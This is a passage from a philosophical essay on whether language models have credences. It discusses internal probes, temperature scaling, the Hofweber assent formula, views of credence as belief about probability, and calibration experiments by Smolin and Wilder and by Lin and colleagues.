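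Probes give some reason to think that they do. Kumaran and colleagues examined Gemma's activations just before it answered, in the version of the test without a fifth option. Linear probes accounted for 58% of the variation in the scaled probability and 39% of the variation in the confidence ratings the model gave when later shown its answer. These two measures correlated only moderately (about 0.3 to 0.4 across the models), yet each helped to predict abstention. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are partial readouts of a richer internal state.

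However, that state only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a probe on the activations ranked the correct one higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scaled probability did so 62% of the time. Either the state represents the chance of being correct and is often badly wrong, or it represents something else fairly well, such as how strongly the four options compete. A weak correlation doesn't rule out the first possibility, since the cautious rabbit's detector represents foxes even though it is usually wrong. But for the state to represent the chance of being correct, the model must at some point have benefited from the state's connection with correctness, and these hard questions provide little evidence of such a connection.

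The steering results don't show an error in the state either. In the table, moving from the strongest low-confidence steering to the strongest high-confidence steering added answers to about 60% of the questions, and roughly half of the added answers were right. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, the model's score would hardly have changed. At each setting, the researchers steered the state in the same direction on every question, which shows what the state does but not whether it was wrong beforehand.

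A correction test would have to adjust the state differently for different questions, and it would have to look at groups of questions, because a single wrong answer doesn't refute a probability of 80%. Suppose a model's internal state corresponds to 80% on 100 questions about obscure prizes, but the model gets only 40 of them right. If it answers whenever the state is above 60%, it gains 40 points and loses 60. A researcher could lower the state to 40% on these questions and leave it unchanged on the rest. If the model then abstained on the obscure prizes and kept answering the other questions, the excessively high state would explain the bad answers. Calling that a misrepresentation would still require that the state's function is to indicate the chance of being correct.

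### Token probabilities and the states behind them

The final token probabilities come after the last layer, so nothing else in the network can use them at that step. Later steps can't use them either, although they can use many of the internal states from earlier steps, because the sampling program passes on only the token it picks. If it picks "Fincher", the model continues in the same way whether that token had a probability of 0.95 or 0.15.

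These probabilities pass a test of use too easily. If someone raises the probability of "Fincher", the program picks "Fincher" more often, just as the engine speeds up when someone pulls the cable. An internal state is a better candidate for representing something beyond the next token because it can affect several things in ways that fit together, including which answer the model gives, whether it abstains, and how it rates its answer afterwards.

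A model's internal state can also be wrong when its output probabilities are not, and vice versa. Late in an Othello game, a model could have a square wrong internally and still give sensible probabilities to the legal moves. Conversely, a model that has correctly stored "Canberra" as Australia's capital may give the word a low probability when predicting the text of a casual post. Later layers can also change the output probabilities. Anthropic researchers often saw features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active just before a particular word and make that word less probable. They suspect, but aren't sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence in its output.

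Temperature scaling changes only the output, so it can't fix an internal state that misrepresents how likely an answer is to be correct. If the output probabilities are merely too extreme, the internal state may still be accurate.

GPT-4o's probabilities on the factual questions best matched its success rate when scaled with a temperature of 4.1. At that temperature, a scaled probability of 77% corresponds to an original probability of more than 99%. The model therefore abstained about half the time on questions where its original output gave one answer a probability of more than 99%, so the original probability is a poor guide to whether the model will abstain.

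## Moving from a represented probability to a credence

A weather service's computer might store the entry "rain tomorrow: 70%" and send a warning whenever the figure exceeds 60%. The entry carries information about rain, has a function, affects what the computer does, and can be wrong. It represents a 70% chance of rain, but it doesn't follow that the computer is 70% confident that it will rain.

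People can also represent one probability while having a different credence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and has just seen it land heads still believes that the chance of heads was 50%, but is almost certain that it landed heads. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues draw the same distinction. A 99% credence that Paris is in France is a very strong belief that Paris is in France, not a belief that there is a 99% chance that it is.

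Language models have a further gap to cross, because their output probabilities belong to tokens, whereas credences concern propositions.

### Are credences beliefs about probability?

Some philosophers think that having a credence just is representing a probability in the right way. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) hold that a high credence in rain is an ordinary belief that rain is highly probable. The degree belongs only to the content of the belief. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, had also argued that credences are a kind of belief. Buchanan and Dogramaci contrast their view with the traditional Bayesian one, on which two people with high and low credence in rain have attitudes of different strengths towards the same content, that it will rain.

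The view depends on what "probable" means. Suppose Amy has a 50% credence that the post office delivered her package this morning. She can't believe that the objective chance is 50%, because she knows the package either came or didn't, which makes the chance 0% or 100%. Explaining her credence as a belief about her own credence would be circular. Defenders therefore appeal to evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. In Buchanan and Dogramaci's example, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to toss a double-headed or a double-tailed coin next. Once the first coin has landed, the objective chance that the next toss lands heads is 0% or 100%, but for anyone who hasn't seen the first toss, the evidential probability is 50%.

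In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) defends the view against a popular objection. Suppose Amy learns that the post office delivered her package if and only if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but hasn't worked out which. Her evidence settles the matter, because the last digit follows from arithmetic she knows. (Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in turn, and this one ends in 2, so the prime ends in 1 and the package came.) Amy therefore knows that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0% or 100%. Yet she seems to have a 50% credence that the package came, since she would take a bet at even odds.

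Lennertz replies that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting a proposition means relying on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. For example, someone can use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while believing that Einstein's are the true ones. Likewise, a diner whose calculations of the tip keep coming to either $45 or $55 may settle on $50, knowing that it is wrong. Lennertz leaves open whether acceptance is a kind of credence. If it isn't, Amy has no 50% credence and only acts as though she had one.

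Schwarz raises a different objection in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* We can make sense of a person who bets heavily on a proposition and sincerely claims to be confident of it, while judging that the evidence is against it. This person may be irrational, but the description isn't contradictory, so confidence and belief about evidential probability must be different states. Lennertz could say that this person accepts that the probability is high while believing that it is low. But then "acceptance" starts to look like another name for the confidence that shows in people's actions.

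Schwarz also considers dropping evidence from the definition, so that to believe "the probability of rain is 70%" is just to be in the state that people report with those words. This may be correct, but it doesn't explain credence if we need the concept of credence to understand that state.

The table compares how much the stored forecast would lack on each view.

| View | What a 70% credence in rain is | What the stored forecast lacks |
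| --- | --- | --- |
| The degree is in the attitude | 70% confidence that it will rain | An attitude towards rain with that strength |
| Credences are beliefs about evidential probability | A belief that the evidence supports rain to degree 70% | Being a belief, and perhaps being about evidence |
| Acceptance also counts | A belief or acceptance with that content | Being a belief or acceptance, and perhaps being about evidence |

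The gap is narrowest if acceptance counts, because to accept a proposition is largely to rely on it in reasoning and action. The computer relies on its figure, but only to send warnings. Unlike Amy, it doesn't use the figure to plan, draw conclusions or settle new questions.

On the traditional view, having a credence doesn't require representing a probability. An animal could have a state that is only about rain, and the strength of that state could determine how far the animal would go to find shelter. The animal would then have something like a degree of confidence in rain without any concept of probability. So a researcher who found no internal state that represents probabilities in a language model would not have shown that the model has no credences.

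### A formula for assent

To get from tokens to propositions, Hofweber and colleagues consider how a model would continue the question "Is it the case that p?" The probability of "yes" alone is too low a measure of how strongly the model believes p, because the model could also assent with "yeah" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including phrases of several tokens, and call the total as(p). They do the same for ways of dissenting and call that total ds(p). Other replies, such as a statement that the model can't discuss the topic, don't count either way. The model's credence in p is then

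$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose the question is whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. "Yes" words have a total probability of 0.60, "no" words 0.20 and other replies 0.20. The formula gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

The formula leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that he did". A speaker should say this only if their credence is high, so Hofweber and colleagues want to measure the credence first and then check whether such phrases match it. They also restrict it to what they call revealed belief, because the formula would give the wrong figure for a model that had learned to lie.

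The formula doesn't guarantee that credences are coherent. Suppose it gives 0.75 for the claim that Fincher directed the film and 0.45 for the claim that he didn't. These add up to 1.20, but the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues allow this because they regard coherence as a norm of rationality, which people often violate too, rather than as part of what a credence is. They think both credences could exceed 0.5 in a model that has only been pretrained, if the training text contradicts itself enough.

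Hofweber and colleagues hold that the norm applies only to models whose training gives them truth as a standard. For those models, they rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. The table shows this for the Fincher example, measuring distance from the truth by the sum of squared errors.

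| Credences in the claim and its denial | Distance if the claim is true | Distance if the claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

Others give coherence a larger role. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes it one of four criteria for deciding whether an internal state represents a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises a result by Freedman and Toni, who found that models can't report their credences in a way that satisfies basic axioms of probability. For Hofweber and colleagues, this would be a sign of irrationality, but if coherence is a criterion for belief, the result is some evidence that the models have no credences to report.

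Probabilities for a claim and its denial that add up to 1.20 seem compatible with having credences, since people's credences could easily add up to that. But if a model assented with a probability of 0.95 to every claim and to its denial, a habit of agreeing would explain its answers better than a very strange set of beliefs would.

The formula can't show that a model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues say that it measures strength of belief "assuming we can talk about belief in the model at all". If we count only "yes" and "no", a program that gives every token the same probability gets a credence of 0.5 in every proposition, although it has learned nothing. The formula also yields a figure for models with only pretraining, which Hofweber and colleagues think generally have no beliefs.

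### The case for model credences

Keeling and Street ask whether there is anything for such a formula to measure. They defend three claims:

- Researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally.
- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, the current ways of measuring them may be so unreliable that most attributions are false.

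Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute confidence to language models, they mean credences of the same kind as people's, which are real mental states that help to cause behaviour. Economists often use "credence" in a weaker sense, for a number that an observer derives from a pattern of choices. Keeling and Street support their reading by ruling out two others. Researchers can't just be talking about token probabilities, because they also attribute confidence in claims about films or logic. Nor are they just looking for useful numbers, because many want models to report their own confidence honestly.

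To argue that such states exist, Keeling and Street set aside what models report about themselves, because training teaches models to mimic people who report their credences. They see more promise in an inference to the best explanation. Some models can move through a simulated space with text commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. If degrees of confidence about the layout best explain this ability, that is a reason to think the models have them. But the models might rely on statistical patterns in text.

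Probes provide some support for attributing credences to models, because they can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true. But Keeling and Street point out that probes could also do this if the model had desires whose strength correlated with the truth. Even a belief-like state might only sort statements into true and false, without degrees of confidence.

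More recent evidence bears on the question of degrees. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease; whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is the werewolf; and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

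For each case, the model gave three judgements of probability and made 13 decisions. Some decisions were equivalent but worded differently. For example, a bet that wins 2 points if the event occurs and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above one third. The same threshold applies if missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their thresholds depended more on the wording. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

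This is better evidence for credences than calibration is, because the hidden number comes in degrees and connects a model's reports with its choices. A barometer makes no choices that its reading could predict.

However, Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The results largely satisfy the economists' definition, as well as the view that having beliefs just means behaving in ways that can be predicted well by attributing beliefs. Keeling and Street's definition requires an internal state that causes the behaviour, and this experiment didn't examine the models' internal states.

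If a language model has a credence, it may not be in the weights alone. Smolin and Wilder had two models generate several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So it may be more accurate to attribute a credence to a model partway through a particular text than to the model in general.

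Other work finds a looser connection between reports and choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' decisions revealed information about a patient's diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) warns that stated confidence may not match a model's actions. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, however, a single stated probability from the best models had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

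### Temperature and other distortions

Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods reveal models' credences, even if models have them. The program randomly samples the number it prints, so any one report matches the model's credence partly by luck. Many reports would be more informative. If nearly all of 100 reports fell between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% would be a reasonable guess.

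But the spread of reports or answers also depends on the temperature setting. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1, so the odds are 3 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root.

| Temperature | Odds | Probability of the first answer | Probability of the second answer |
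| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.73 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A user can choose any of these settings without changing the model's weights. If the model's credence is in its weights, it can't be 0.90, 0.75 and 0.63 at once. The assent formula has the same problem. If only "yes" and "no" count, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 also give odds of 3 to 1, so the credence of 0.75 becomes 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5.

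Keeling and Street offer a reply on behalf of those who measure credences this way. The temperature that developers used in training, usually 1, is special because training adjusted the weights so that the probabilities at that temperature would fit the text. Other temperatures distort the result. For the same reason, researchers should sample from all the tokens and not just the most probable ones. On this reply, the figure to use in the example is 0.75.

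The reply makes the choice of temperature less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the probabilities at that temperature are credences. As Keeling and Street note, we still lack an account of why a model's credence should be reflected in how often it gives an answer. People's credences usually aren't reflected this way. Someone who is 75% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* will answer "Fincher" every time, because that is always their best guess. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a rational agent who only wants to be right gives the most probable answer, and it distinguishes a model's credence from the distribution of its sampled answers.

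Treating the probabilities at the training temperature of 1 as credences also has the awkward consequence that GPT-4o is severely overconfident, since its probabilities best matched its success rate at a temperature of 4.1 in the abstention experiments. Choosing the probabilities at 4.1 instead would mean that the researchers found the model's credences by checking its answers against the correct ones. Different stages of training may also shape the probabilities for different purposes. *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper on using token probabilities to estimate probabilities in the world, argues that these stages and the ways people use models call for different and potentially conflicting distributions.

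Keeling and Street also consider the ratio in the assent formula and reject it, mainly because replies such as "probably" and "unlikely" express an attitude to the claim but are neither plain assent nor plain dissent. Suppose "probably" accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 assigned to other replies in the Fincher example. The ratio is 0.75 if "probably" is ignored and 0.72 / 0.92, or 0.78, if it counts as full assent. Presumably it should count for less than a "yes", but nothing determines how much less.

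Hofweber and colleagues would leave such replies out, which can have strange results. Suppose a model replies "unlikely" with a probability of 0.90, "yes" with 0.09 and "no" with 0.01. The formula gives it a credence of 0.90 in a claim it calls unlikely 90% of the time.

Another difficulty is that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, and there is no good reason to prefer one wording. Smolin and Wilder's method avoids this choice by treating each answer as a noisy sign of a single hidden number. Like estimating a temperature from several imperfect thermometers, this assumes there is one quantity to estimate.

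### What the thermometer argument proves

The barometer version of the thermometer argument, in which the barometer displays percentages, shows that good calibration is not sufficient for having credences. It doesn't follow that calibrated systems lack them. To show that a language model has no credences, the argument would also need the premise that the model is like the barometer in every way that matters. Calibration can't establish this premise, and evidence that one hidden number predicts both a model's reports and its choices counts against it.

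Calibration isn't necessary for credences either. If someone is 90% sure of each of many claims and only 60% of them are true, they are badly calibrated because their credences are too high.

Calibration can still be evidence of credences if it would be less likely without them. Calibration that engineers produce by temperature scaling is not evidence, because the procedure would work whether or not the model had credences. A model that imitates a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs is a harder case. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin and colleagues regard this as a kind of dishonesty, since the probabilities the model states would misrepresent its own state.

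Imitating a person's confidence works only if the model is good at the same things as the person. Suppose that people are right on 95% of arithmetic questions and 50% of computer security questions, while a model is right on 40% and 80%. If the model copied a well-calibrated person, its confidence would be 55 percentage points too high on arithmetic and 30 points too low on security.

Lin and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, where its abilities differed greatly from people's. They trained it to state its confidence in its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of questions. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the average squared error of its confidence was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, its error was 0.155, about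 the same as the 0.153 for a constant confidence. Simple rules, such as going by the size of the numbers, couldn't explain its performance. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

The experiment makes imitation of people an unlikely explanation. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 learned which types of problem it tends to get wrong, since the target figure for each training problem was its success rate on problems of that type. A teacher can similarly predict that a pupil will get 60% of the long divisions right without being 60% confident in any particular answer, because the teacher can check the answer. If GPT-3 learned only to predict success rates, its figures represented a probability, as the weather service's entry does, but might not have been its credence in the answer beside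 them.

One test would be to give a model evidence about a single answer, such as a correct check of one of its sums. The represented probability should change if it is a credence in that answer, but stay almost the same if it is an estimate of how often the model solves such problems.
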